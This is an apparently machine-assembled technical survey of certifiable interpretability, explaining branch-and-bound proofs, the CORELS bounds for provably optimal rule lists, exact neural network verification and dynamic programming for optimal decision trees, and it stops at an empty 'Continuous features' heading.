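# Certifiable interpretability: what optimal rule learning and exact neural network verification can prove

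## What can be certified about a model, and how a bound proves it

Interpretability research tries to make the behaviour of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of its findings rest on samples. A researcher runs a model on some inputs, switches parts of it off, and describes what changes. Samples can refute a general statement, but they can prove one only if they cover every case. The 2017 paper *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra as saying that testing "shows the presence, not the absence of bugs".

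Two research programmes produce certificates. A certificate is a computed result that proves a stated claim for every case in a stated set. The first programme learns small rule-based models and proves that no better one exists in a stated class. The second takes a trained neural network and proves that it has some property on every input in a stated region. A certificate's worth therefore depends on the claim and the size of the set.

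### Rule lists, trees, networks and circuits

A rule list is an ordered series of if-then rules followed by a default prediction, and the first rule that applies to a case decides it. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2018) gives a list of three rules for predicting whether someone will reoffend within two years. The first rule predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, the second predicts yes for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and the third predicts yes for people with more than three prior offences. The default prediction is no.

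A decision tree tests one condition at a time and follows a different branch for each result. For example, a tree might predict yes if a person has more than three priors, and otherwise test the person's age. Every rule list is a decision tree, and every decision tree can be rewritten as an equivalent rule list, though the length may differ.

Each layer of a ReLU network computes weighted sums of its inputs and then applies ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use the one-neuron example f(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) + 3, which equals 3 for every x up to 0.5 and then rises linearly. Transformers, the networks behind language models, also contain attention heads. At each position in a text, a head assigns weights to the tokens (words or pieces of words)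 and passes on information mainly from those with large weights.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives the example of a toy network that combines six components by exclusive-or, which cancels equal bits. After the cancellations, the output always equals the second input bit. One component computes that bit by itself, so it alone is a circuit for everything the network does.

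### Five claims, and what "every" ranges over

People use "interpretability" for at least five different claims, which are easy to confuse because they all sound like "we know what this model is doing".

*No simpler or more accurate model exists in this class.* This claim covers every model in the class, which for Angelino and colleagues means every rule list that can be built from a fixed set of candidate rules. With 100 candidates and at most five rules per list, there are about 9.1 billion lists. The claim needs a single score to be exact, so they add a small penalty for each rule to the fraction of training cases the list gets wrong. At a penalty of 0.01, an extra rule has to correct more than 1% of the training cases to lower the score. A list with the best possible score may therefore be less accurate than a longer list, but no other list can be at least as good on both accuracy and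 length and strictly better on one.

*These input features suffice for this prediction.* This claim means that the prediction stays the same for every value the other features could take in some allowed region. Such a set of features is called a sufficient explanation. In the rule list above, age and sex suffice for the prediction "yes" for a 19-year-old man, because the first rule applies whatever his record. Nobody can read a sufficient explanation off a neural network in the same way. Proving that a few pixels determine an image's label requires accounting for all the values the other pixels could take in the allowed region.

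A circuit can be certified as faithful to the network, meaning that its output stays within a stated tolerance of the full model's. To test a circuit alone, researchers replace the activations (intermediate values) of everything outside it with chosen values, which is called patching. Hadad and colleagues certify some circuits for all inputs within a small distance of chosen examples, with the patched values fixed. They certify others for all patched values that the network could produce on a region of inputs, with the test inputs fixed. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) instead verifies a circuit for closing quotation marks on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, and concludes that a claim must include the domain it covers.

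Interpretability researchers claim that particular attention heads do particular jobs. For example, when a token recurs in a text, an induction head attends to whatever followed it last time and copies that (*Not All Attention Is Equal*, 2026). Taken literally, such a claim covers all texts, but the usual evidence is much narrower. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) lists the customary grounds for assigning a component its role: removing it damages a behaviour, its activation encodes information about the task, and restoring the activation repairs the damage. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead certifies that the token with the largest weight stays the same under every small change to the numbers that represent one input. Although this covers far less than all texts, it was enough to distinguish two heads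 in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that earlier work had given the same label.

A proof can test how well an explanation accounts for a model's accuracy. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Running a model on all 16,777,216 possible sequences proves its exact accuracy, but this proof is very long. The explanation "the head attends most to the largest number and copies it" allows a much shorter proof that accuracy is at least some figure. The shorter proof gives only a lower bound because it must assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents the procedure as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, whatever its source.

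### How an exhausted search becomes a proof

Checking every case individually is a valid proof when there are 16 million cases, but it is impractical for very large classes of models and impossible for a continuous region of inputs. Branch and bound, which Ailsa Land and Alison Doig devised at the London School of Economics in 1960, avoids this by ruling out whole sets of candidates at once.

Suppose that lower scores are better. The search keeps an incumbent, which is the best candidate found so far, and a list of open sets that between them contain everything it has not yet dealt with. It then repeats four steps:

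1. Take an open set and compute a lower bound for it, a number that no candidate in the set can fall below.
2. If the bound is at least as high as the incumbent's score, discard the set.
3. Otherwise score a candidate from the set, and make it the new incumbent if it is better.
4. Split what remains into parts that together cover it, and put the parts back on the list.

The search ends when the list is empty. Bounds often come from a relaxation, an easier problem whose solutions include all those of the original. No solution to the original can therefore score below the easier problem's best score.

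Suppose a rule list's score is its training error plus a penalty of 0.01 per rule, and the best list found so far scores 0.20. If three particular rules at the start of a list already misclassify 18% of the training data, later rules cannot correct those mistakes, because the first rule that applies to an example determines its prediction. Every list that begins with those three rules therefore scores at least 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21, so the search can discard them all without evaluating any more.

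When the list is empty, the search has either scored each candidate or discarded it as part of a set whose lower bound was no better than the incumbent at that moment. Incumbents only improve, so no candidate can beat the final one. The proof requires valid bounds and splits that leave out no candidates. The incumbent can come from any source, including a guess.

A search that stops early still proves that no candidate can score below the smallest lower bound among the open sets, or below the incumbent's score if that is smaller. The optimality gap is the incumbent's score minus this limit. Gurobi's *Mixed Integer Programming (MIP)*, a primer from a maker of optimisation software, explains that a gap of zero demonstrates optimality. If the incumbent scores 0.20 and the smallest open bound is 0.17, a better list may exist, but none scores below 0.17. Loose bounds slow the search but don't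 invalidate the proof. Without useful bounds, the search has to check every candidate.

### Searching over models and searching over inputs

Optimal rule learning holds the data fixed and searches over models. CORELS, an algorithm by Angelino and colleagues, splits a set of rule lists by trying each possible next rule.

Network verification holds the model fixed and searches over inputs. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues describe, tries to prove that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where F encodes the property to be proved (for instance, the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival). The search discards any region whose lower bound on F is above zero, using zero in place of the incumbent. It stops if it finds an input with F(x) ≤ 0, which is a counterexample. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* recast the leading verification methods of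 its time as special cases of this search.

The one-neuron network F(x) = ReLU(x) − x + 0.5, with x anywhere from −1 to 1, shows how the loop works. ReLU(x) is at least 0 and −x is at least −1, so F is at least −0.5. This bound is too weak to prove that F is positive, so the next step is to split the region at zero, where the neuron switches on. To the left, ReLU(x) is 0 and −x is at least 0, so F is at least 0.5. To the right, ReLU(x) equals x, so the two terms cancel and F is exactly 0.5. Together, the bounds on the two sides prove that F is positive for all of the infinitely many inputs in the region. *Fast and Complete* (2020) describes the same method for larger networks, splitting a chosen neuron into its negative and positive cases.

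A proof that a rule list is optimal covers every model in the class, but only for one data set, so it doesn't apply to people outside that data. Verification instead fixes the network's weights and proves a property over a continuum of inputs. If the network is retrained, the proof no longer applies. Certificates for sufficient explanations, circuits, attention heads and accuracy bounds are all verification results, because the model stays fixed. Finding the smallest sufficient explanation or the smallest faithful circuit also requires an outer search over subsets, with a verification problem to solve at each step.

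*Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) defines a verifier as sound if every property it proves holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. In the example, the single bound of −0.5 is sound but incomplete, because F is positive everywhere and the bound alone could not prove it. Splitting can make the verifier complete for ReLU networks. These networks have finitely many neurons, each with two cases, so after enough splits only linear functions remain, and those can be bounded exactly. The search is sound as long as the bound for each part is sound.

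A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. In practice the search has a limited budget, and the verifier of Li and colleagues returns an inconclusive result when that budget runs out. An inconclusive result is not evidence of a fault. Somani retrained a small transformer and got "unknown" for both of its tasks at every radius tried, without finding one wrong decision. Soundness is essential, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound.

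### Understanding is an empirical question

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. Because this definition depends on what people understand, no search over models or inputs can settle whether a model is interpretable, and someone has to ask people.

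In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features or eight. Some participants saw the model's workings, and others saw a black box. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but no better at following it when doing so would have helped. In the first experiment, people who saw the workings were also worse at correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments. That difference essentially disappeared in a later experiment when the researchers added a note pointing out what was unusual, which suggests that the extra detail had distracted people from noticing it.

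It is also unclear whether rules are preferable to other forms. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested 340 people and found that linear weights helped more with judging a model of wine quality, while decision-tree rules helped more with a model of mushroom edibility. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) calls the results on size and interpretability limited and conflicting, and argues that shorter rules are not necessarily easier to interpret.

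A proof still needs a formal proxy for interpretability, and somebody has to choose it before the search starts. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such a proxy if experiments with people have already validated it, which leaves an optimisation problem. Both research programmes mostly use size as the proxy. Angelino and colleagues penalise each rule, and Hadad and colleagues follow what they call a common convention that smaller circuits are more interpretable. The certificate applies only to the chosen proxy. If the penalty per rule rises from 0.01 to 0.02, a different, shorter list may become the proven optimum.

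## Bounds that make rule lists provably optimal

Given a table of records with yes-or-no labels, CORELS, the algorithm of Angelino and colleagues, searches for the best-scoring rule list that can be built from a fixed pool of candidate conditions, such as "more than three priors". A rule captures the records for which it is the first in the list to apply. CORELS sets each rule's prediction to the majority label among the records it captures, so it only has to search over which conditions to use and in what order.

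In symbols, the score of a list d is

R(d) = ℓ(d) + λK

where ℓ(d) is the training error, K is the number of rules before the default, and λ is the penalty per rule.

### A bound that holds for every extension

The rules before the default form the list's prefix. Some of the list's errors come from the prefix (ℓp) and the rest from the default (ℓ0), so R = ℓp + ℓ0 + λK. Leaving out the default's errors gives the central bound in CORELS:

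b = ℓp + λK

Every list that begins with this prefix scores at least b = ℓp + λK. Later rules and the default can add errors but cannot remove those the prefix has already made, so the list's error is at least ℓp, and its penalty is at least λK.

Suppose there are 100 training records, λ is 0.02, and the incumbent has two rules and 15 errors, so its score is 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19. A one-rule prefix with 18 errors has b = 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.20, so CORELS discards the prefix and every list that begins with it.

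Another one-rule prefix has 16 errors, so b = 0.18. That is below the incumbent's score of 0.19, so CORELS has to score the list made of this rule and a default. The list replaces the incumbent only if the default makes no errors, since one error would raise the score to 0.19. CORELS can skip all extensions of the prefix. Each has at least one more rule, which adds another 0.02, so none can score below b + λ = 0.20. This refinement is called one-step lookahead.

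### Limits on length and on single rules

The penalty limits how long an optimal list can be. A list of K rules scores at least λK from the penalty alone, and an optimal list cannot score above the incumbent, so K is at most the incumbent's score divided by λ. In the example, 0.19/0.02 = 9.5, so no optimal list has more than 9 rules. We can compute a weaker limit before the search begins. The list with no rules predicts the majority label and is wrong on at most half the records, so an optimal list has at most 1/(2λ) rules, or 25 here.

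The same reasoning limits how many rules can be added to a particular prefix. A one-rule prefix with 10 errors has a bound of b = 0.12. Each further rule adds at least 0.02, so after three more rules the bound could be as low as 0.18, but after four it would be at least 0.20.

Every rule in an optimal list captures at least a fraction λ of the records. If a rule is deleted, the records it captured pass to later rules or to the default, which at worst get all of them wrong. The error rises by at most the fraction of records the rule captured, and the penalty falls by λ. If that fraction were smaller than λ, the shorter list would score better, so the original would not be optimal. A stronger bound requires each rule to classify at least a fraction λ of the records correctly, because the records it gets wrong cannot add to the error when it is deleted. In the example, every rule must classify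 at least two records correctly.

The first of these conditions can narrow the pool of candidates before the search begins. If fewer than a fraction λ of all records satisfy a candidate, it cannot capture enough records in any list, so leaving it out does not weaken the proof.

The deletion argument works only if the shortened list still belongs to the class. Angelino and colleagues point out that their support bounds fail for falling rule lists, in which the estimated risk must decrease from each rule to the next. Deleting a rule passes its records to later rules, which can break that order. *Falling Trees* (2026) builds such lists with an earlier algorithm based on Monte Carlo tree search, which is partly random, and treats the result as near-optimal.

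### Reordered rules and indistinguishable records

Two prefixes that contain the same rules in different orders capture the same records overall, but they can make different numbers of errors. Suppose rule A predicts yes, rule B predicts no, and both apply to 10 records, of which 8 are labelled yes. The list gets 2 of these wrong if A comes first and 8 wrong if B does. Any rules that follow apply to the same remaining records either way, so they add the same errors and the same penalty. The difference in errors therefore stays the same however the list continues, and CORELS needs to extend only the better order.

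CORELS applies this permutation bound using a "symmetry-aware map", a lookup table with one entry for each set of rules it has tried. Each entry holds the best order found so far and its bound. If a new prefix has a smaller bound than the stored order of the same rules, CORELS stores the new order and deletes everything it had built from the old one. Otherwise, it drops the new prefix.

With 100 candidates and at most five rules, the permutation bound reduces the 9.1 billion possible prefixes to about 390 million. With 1,000 candidates and ten rules, it reduces about 10³⁰ prefixes to 2.7 × 10²⁴, which is still far too many to search without the other bounds. Angelino and colleagues also proved a more general version for prefixes that capture the same records with different rules, but did not find an efficient way to use it.

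The equivalent-points bound comes from records in the data that satisfy exactly the same candidate rules but have opposite labels. For example, two men may be the same age and have no priors, but only one reoffends. Every list makes the same prediction for both, so it gets one of them wrong. In a larger group of records that satisfy the same rules, every list makes at least as many errors as there are records with the rarer label.

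The bound b includes no errors from the default rule. CORELS can tighten it by adding b0, the fraction of training records that are forced errors and not captured by the prefix. A later rule that captures one record in a group captures the whole group, so these errors remain whether a later rule or the default makes the prediction. Every extension of the prefix therefore scores at least b + b0.

The earlier one-rule prefix with 10 errors had room for three more rules. Suppose 20 of the records its rule doesn't cover are indistinguishable, with 12 labelled no and 8 labelled yes. The bound then rises from 0.12 to 0.20, and CORELS can discard the prefix immediately.

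When CORELS adds a rule to a prefix, it applies the bounds in roughly this order, with the cheap checks first:

1. Count the records that the new rule captures, and drop the new prefix if they are less than a fraction λ of the data.
2. Do the same for the records that the rule gets right.
3. Add λ and the rule's errors to the old prefix's b, and drop the new prefix if the result is at least the incumbent's score.
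4. Score the list that ends here with a default, and make it the incumbent if it is better.
5. Add the forced errors and one more λ to b, and drop the prefix if the total is at least the incumbent's score.
6. Check the map for a better order of the same rules. If there is none, put the prefix in the queue for later extension.

*Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (2023) notes that the order in which CORELS takes prefixes from the queue can affect its speed but not the optimal score, given enough time and memory.

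### Finding the optimum and proving it

Angelino and colleagues tested CORELS on two prediction problems. The first was whether people in Broward County, Florida, would face a new charge within two years. The data covered 6,907 people with scores from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and 46% of them did face a new charge in that time. Thirteen yes-or-no features, used singly and in pairs, gave about 122 candidate rules.

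The second problem was to predict whether New York police would find a weapon on someone they had stopped and then frisked or searched. One data set had 29,595 records from 2014 and 46 candidates, and another had 325,800 records from 2008 to 2012 and up to 28 candidates. Police found weapons in only 3–5% of cases, so the researchers resampled the training data to balance the labels, which brought the larger training set to 566,839 records.

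On the 2014 stop-and-frisk data, they varied λ and averaged over ten training sets:

| λ | Rules in the optimal list | Time to find it | Time to prove it optimal | Prefix bounds computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2 | well under a second | 0.6 seconds | 70,000 |
| 0.01 | 3 | well under a second | 70 seconds | 7.5 million |
| 0.0025 | 6–10 | 56 seconds | 27 minutes | 150 million |

On the recidivism data, with λ at 0.005, CORELS found the optimal list in about a second and took about a minute to prove it was optimal. Someone who only wants a good list could therefore stop much earlier and report the optimality gap.

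The short lists predicted about as well as more complicated models. On held-out recidivism data, their average accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS, which requires answers to more than 130 questions. Eight other methods, including random forests and support vector machines, did not differ significantly from either in accuracy. When limited to age and prior offences, CORELS found the same two-rule list in all ten training sets, and its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS.

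In the weapon results on the 2014 data, logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost (a method that combines many weak classifiers) found the most weapons but also raised the most false alarms. CORELS ranked in the middle for weapons found and raised relatively few false alarms. On the larger data set, its best lists found at least half of the weapons while selecting well under 25% of the stops. A three-feature points score that other researchers had proposed had to select over 30% of the stops to find a comparable share.

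The certificate does not extend to these held-out figures, but it rules out the possibility that a disappointing result came from the search missing a better short list. It also lets researchers grade faster methods against the optimum. *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026) observes that greedy heuristics, which choose one rule or split at a time, often turn out to be optimal or close to it.

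### Removing one bound at a time

To measure what each component contributes, Angelino and colleagues removed one at a time and ran the search again:

| Version | Recidivism (λ = 0.005, about 122 candidates) | Stop-and-frisk, 2014 (λ = 0.01, 46 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| Full CORELS | 0.98 minutes | 1.1 minutes |
| Shortest prefixes first, instead of lowest bound first | 1.1 times slower | 2.0 times slower |
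| No conditions on single rules | 1.5 times slower | 1.1 times slower |
| No lookahead | 13.3 times slower | 1.6 times slower |
| No symmetry-aware map | 8.4 times slower | more than 68 times slower |
| No equivalent-points bound | more than 180 times slower | 3.8 times slower |

The "more than" entries are for runs that the researchers stopped early. Without the equivalent-points bound, the recidivism runs lasted over two hours and used about 250 gigabytes of memory. In three of the ten training sets, the search still had not found the optimal list by then. Without the map, one stop-and-frisk run took more than two days.

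The recidivism data suggest why forced errors matter so much. The best lists misclassify about a third of the records, so the incumbent scores around 0.35. Each extra rule adds only 0.005, so a prefix with few errors of its own could gain dozens of rules before b reached 0.35. But 13 yes-or-no features cannot separate some 6,200 training records very finely, so many of the errors are probably unavoidable. Counting them early raises b most of the way to the incumbent's score. Full CORELS never had to examine a prefix of more than five rules, while the version without this bound had reached at least eleven when it stopped.

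On the stop-and-frisk data, full CORELS examined prefixes of eleven rules. Eleven rules can be ordered in about 40 million ways and five in only 120, which would explain why the map was so much more important there.

The conditions on single rules made little difference in either case. This result may understate their value, since the researchers had used the minimum-support condition to remove weak candidates from the recidivism pool before the search.

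General-purpose solvers have done worse on this problem. Rudin and Ertekin had earlier given the same kind of objective to an integer-programming solver, which optimises over whole-number variables under linear constraints. According to *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2020), that approach could not prove optimality on the data Rudin and Ertekin tested, which had at most 3,000 records and 60 features.

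### Where the search becomes too large

For the recidivism problem, CORELS examined about 28 million prefixes, which Angelino and colleagues estimate would take 36 seconds on a laptop. At the same speed, checking every prefix of up to five rules would take nine hours and would not prove optimality, because without the bounds a longer list might still be better. Checking every prefix of up to ten rules would take 21 million years.

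The number of candidate rules is a bigger obstacle than the number of records. *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists* (2022) gives the worst-case running time as the number of prefixes visited multiplied by the number of records. Doubling the records therefore doubles the worst-case time, whereas doubling the candidate rules multiplies the number of five-rule prefixes by at least 32. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, likewise conclude that CORELS can handle hundreds of thousands of records but only a small number of features.

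The number of candidate rules grows quickly when rules can combine features. With 28 yes-or-no features and at most two conditions per rule, there are up to 406 candidates, and with 500 features there are about 125,000. The CORELS experiments used at most 189 candidates, although the algorithm was designed for about 1,000 candidates and lists of up to ten rules. Angelino and colleagues expect the search to be especially difficult when many relevant features are highly correlated, because large parts of the search space are then hard to exclude.

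A small λ makes the proof harder too. Reducing it from 0.01 to 0.0025 on the stop-and-frisk data raised the maximum queue size from 130,000 to 2.5 million prefixes. If λ were zero, the lookahead and the conditions on single rules would exclude nothing, and only the size of the pool would limit the length of a list. The optimal lists also varied more between training sets at the smallest λ.

Even a finished proof covers only lists made from the candidates supplied. With λ at 0.01 and location among the features, the provably optimal list for the larger New York data set predicted a weapon if the officer had reported a suspicious object or if the stop was on transit authority property. Without the location features, the provably optimal list used the suspicious object and whether the stop was indoors. Similarly, the recidivism certificate does not cover lists containing a rule with three conditions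 or an age limit that falls inside one of the five age bands the researchers chose.

A proof can sometimes cover rules outside the pool that was searched. *J-Miner* (2026) looks for compact rules that reproduce the decisions of a classifier built from a language model. It too leaves rare variables out of its search, but it bounds how much they could improve the match. If the best one- or two-variable rule it finds would still fall short with that much improvement, this proves that no rule of that size is good enough on the data used to construct the rules.

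### Rule lists and rule sets after CORELS

Yu and colleagues build the rules during the search instead of drawing them from a fixed pool. They write a logical formula that can be made true exactly when some list of at most N conditions and predictions fits the data. They then give it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula true. If no such values exist, no list of that size fits. A variant with weighted clauses allows errors and trades them against size.

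Yu and colleagues measure a list's size by counting every condition and every prediction, whereas CORELS applies the same penalty to a rule with one condition as to a rule with two. In an example with eight records and five features, the smallest list that classifies every record correctly has three conditions and four predictions, for a size of 7: yes if A, otherwise no if B, otherwise yes if C, otherwise no. On its own, the rule for C would misclassify one of the four records that satisfy C, but the rule for B classifies that record first.

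They argue that choosing rules in advance can miss rules like C, which are useful only at a particular position in the list. This objection has limited force against CORELS, because its support threshold provably removes only rules that no optimal list contains. It applies fully to rules with more conditions than the pool allows. The drawback of building rules during the search is that the formula's size grows with the product of the list's size, the number of records and the number of features. Yu and colleagues can speed up the search by solving for one label at a time, but this may miss the optimal list. In the eight-record example, solving this way gives a list of size 8.

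The rules in a rule set have no order. In the simplest kind, the prediction is yes if any rule applies. Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, enumerate individual rules and then choose the smallest selection that covers the data. This scaled better than earlier methods that used a solver to build the whole set at once.

Column generation is another way to handle a pool of rules too large to list. It begins with a few rules, solves a relaxation of the selection problem, and then searches for a missing rule that would improve the result. If an exact search finds none, the relaxation's value accounts for every possible rule. That search is hard. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2025 method by Röber and colleagues that replaces it with a fast heuristic based on decision trees. The method handles large data sets but can't prove that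 no useful rule is missing.

A smaller class of models also makes an exact answer easier to find. *Optimal Pattern Detection Tree for Symbolic Rule-Based Classification* (2026) uses discrete optimisation to find the single rule that best balances the number of records it covers against the number it gets wrong.

Pellegrina and Vandin (2024), in *Scalable Rule Lists Learning with Sampling*, handle data sets with millions of records by running CORELS on a random sample. They prove how large the sample must be for the resulting list to be nearly optimal on the full data with a chosen probability, which they set at 95%. The required size depends on the number of features, the maximum length of lists and rules, and the desired precision, but not on the number of records. The method was up to 100 times faster than CORELS on data with up to 11 million records, where each rule had a single condition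 and the maximum list length ranged from three to eight rules. Pellegrina and Vandin made six of the eight data sets by copying smaller ones 100 or 200 times, which slows CORELS down without changing the problem.

The guarantee is weaker than a certificate because it can fail for an unlucky sample and allows a list that scores worse than the optimal one. At the tightest setting tested, if the true optimum scores 0.19, the method guarantees a list that scores no more than about 0.24. In the experiments, the lists scored much closer to the optimum, with differences orders of magnitude smaller than the score itself.

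## Dynamic programming for optimal decision trees

Each rule in a rule list captures some records and leaves the others for the rest of the list. A split in a decision tree instead produces two groups of records, and the best subtree for one group does not depend on how the tree treats the other. A search can therefore optimise the two subtrees separately and add their errors. Dynamic programming solves a problem this way, by combining stored solutions to smaller problems of the same kind.

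Let V(A, d) be the fewest errors that any tree of depth d or less can make on a set of records A, where depth is the largest number of tests a record can face. The tree can stop at once and predict the majority label. Or it can test a feature f, which divides A into the records that have the feature (A₁) and those that lack it (A₀):

V(A, d) = min{ m(A), min over f of [V(A₁, d − 1) + V(A₀, d − 1)] }

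Here m(A) is the number of records in A with the rarer label, and V(A, 0) = m(A).

Older methods such as CART and C4.5 choose their splits greedily. In *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees*, Zou, Mao and colleagues (2026) show how this can fail, using four records that are labeled yes if exactly one of two features is present and no otherwise. Splitting on either feature leaves one yes and one no on each side, so neither split seems to help. Testing one feature and then the other classifies all four records correctly.

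### Fourteen million trees, 1,161 subproblems

Suppose there are 10 yes-or-no features. If we ignore the predictions at the leaves and let a tree repeat a test, the number of trees of depth up to d is T(d) = 1 + 10 · T(d − 1)², with T(0) = 1. This gives 11 trees of depth up to one, 1,211 of depth up to two, and about 14.7 million of depth up to three.

The recursion can reuse subproblems across trees because the records that reach a node depend on the conditions along the path but not on their order. For example, "over 60, then no priors" and "no priors, then over 60" lead to the same subproblem. Each condition in a set uses a different feature, answered yes or no, so there are 1 + 20 + 180 + 960 = 1,161 sets of up to three conditions. At depth four the number of trees rises to about 2 × 10¹⁵, but there are only 4,521 sets of conditions. Tu and Fan (2026), in *Scaling Optimal Classification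 Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction*, use this count to bound the work of a tree search.

CORELS also avoids repeating work when the same rules appear in a different order, but a rule list leaves only one group of records still to classify, so CORELS cannot split the remaining problem in two.

### Hard in general, polynomial at a fixed depth

Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that constructing optimal binary decision trees is NP-complete. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (Brita, van der Linden and Demirović, 2025) cites this result for the claim that finding the tree with the smallest training error within a size limit is NP-hard. If an algorithm could always find that tree in polynomial time, every problem whose solutions are easy to check could be solved in polynomial time too.

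The difficulty comes from letting the size limit grow with the problem. Xi He (2025), in *Foundational theory for optimal decision tree problems. I. Algorithmic and geometric foundation*, points out that the problem becomes polynomial once the depth or the number of splits is fixed. He and Little (2025), in *Provably optimal decision trees with arbitrary splitting rules in polynomial time*, give an algorithm whose worst-case time grows as K! · N^(K+1) for K splits and N records, for a fixed number of features. A full tree of depth three has seven splits, so with 1,000 records the formula gives about 5 × 10²⁷ steps, which is too many to run. Practical methods depend on solving far fewer subproblems than the worst case allows.

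### Caches and bounds

Nijssen and Fromont introduced DL8, an early dynamic programming method for trees, in 2007. Its successor, DL8.5 (Aglin, Nijssen and Schaus, 2020), added branch and bound and a better cache for storing solved subproblems. A cache can identify a subproblem by its conditions or by the records that satisfy them. Using the records finds more repeated subproblems, because different conditions sometimes select the same records, but it takes more memory.

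He and Little object that caching generally needs too much memory to be practical, and that earlier work on yes-or-no features used it incorrectly. Reusing cached values is safe in the recursion above because V depends only on the records and the remaining depth. Memory also seems manageable for shallow trees. Brita and colleagues' algorithm, ConTree, needed at most 123 megabytes at depth four on 16 data sets. At depth six, it needed about 20 gigabytes for the largest data set.

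GOSDT, the subject of *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees* (2020), minimises the training error plus a penalty λ for each leaf. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) describes the upper and lower bounds it keeps for each subproblem. Suppose there are 100 records and λ is 0.02. If 30 records reach a node and 12 of them have the rarer label, stopping there adds 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.14 to the objective, which is an upper bound. Splitting produces at least two leaves, so it adds at least 0.04, which is a lower bound.

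These bounds tighten as the search solves smaller subproblems. Suppose the lower bounds for the two sides of a split on feature A add up to 0.11, while the upper bounds for the two sides of a split on B add up to 0.10. Then A cannot be the best split, and the search can drop it without computing its exact value. If someone stops GOSDT early, it reports the remaining optimality gap.

GOSDT and its predecessor OSDT also contributed the similarity bound, which uses the result for one subproblem to bound the errors on another that shares most of its records. If the best tree of a given depth makes θ errors on one set, and a second set lacks r of those records, then the best tree of that depth makes at least θ − r errors on the second set, whatever new records it contains. This holds because the best tree for the second set would make at most r additional errors on the first, all on the missing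 records, and its total there must be at least θ. For example, if θ is 40 and r is 6, no tree of that depth can make fewer than 34 errors on the second set.

MurTree (Demirović and colleagues, 2022) introduced a limit on the number of splits and a special solver for trees of depth two. The solver counts how many records with each label have each feature and each pair of features. Suppose that among 40 records labelled yes, 25 have feature A, 18 have B and 10 have both. By subtraction, 15 have only A, 8 have only B and 7 have neither. With the same counts for the other label, the solver can score every tree of depth two without going through the data again. In the ten-feature example, a depth-three search needs this solver for the 20 single conditions and never has to treat the 1,140 longer sets as separate subproblems. However, the number of pairs to count grows with the square of the number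 of features.

STreeD (van der Linden, de Weerdt and Demirović, 2023) extended the approach from counting errors to any separable objective, meaning one where the best subtree at a node does not depend on choices elsewhere in the tree. Tu and Fan's examples of such objectives include unequal penalties for different errors, the F₁-score and measures of fairness between groups.

### Why specialised search overtook mixed-integer programming

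In 2017 Dimitris Bertsimas and Jack Dunn published OCT, which describes a whole tree with variables and linear constraints and uses a general-purpose solver for the search. Some variables specify the feature and threshold at each node, and others specify the prediction at each leaf. Another group has a zero-or-one variable for each pair of record and leaf, which indicates whether the record ends up in that leaf. With 10,000 records and the eight leaves of a depth-three tree, this group alone has 80,000 variables.

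The solver gets its lower bounds from a relaxation that lets whole-number variables take fractional values. A record can then go partly to one leaf and partly to another, so the relaxed tree may appear to make almost no errors. Brita and colleagues ran OCT on 16 data sets, looking only for trees of depth two, and after four hours it had not proved optimality on any of them. On 11, the gap was still 100% of the incumbent's score, so the lower bound was zero and the solver had not ruled out a perfect tree. RS-OCT, a later mixed-integer method with stronger bounds, finished on two of the data sets. ConTree took at most 0.3 seconds on each of the 16.

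Specialised methods have no such variables, because they only have to count the labels among the records that reach a leaf. *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026) identifies this quick scoring of leaves as an advantage that its own problem lacks, because each of its leaves contains a model of customers' choices that has to be fitted numerically.

Mixed-integer programming remains more flexible and can handle splits on weighted sums of features. Vidal and Ferry call mathematical programming the most versatile of the approaches. Early results from mixed-integer programming need some care, though. According to He and Little, OSDT's developers noticed that one of the trees in Bertsimas and Dunn's figures was not optimal. The code was not public, so the reason remains unclear.

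### Continuous features

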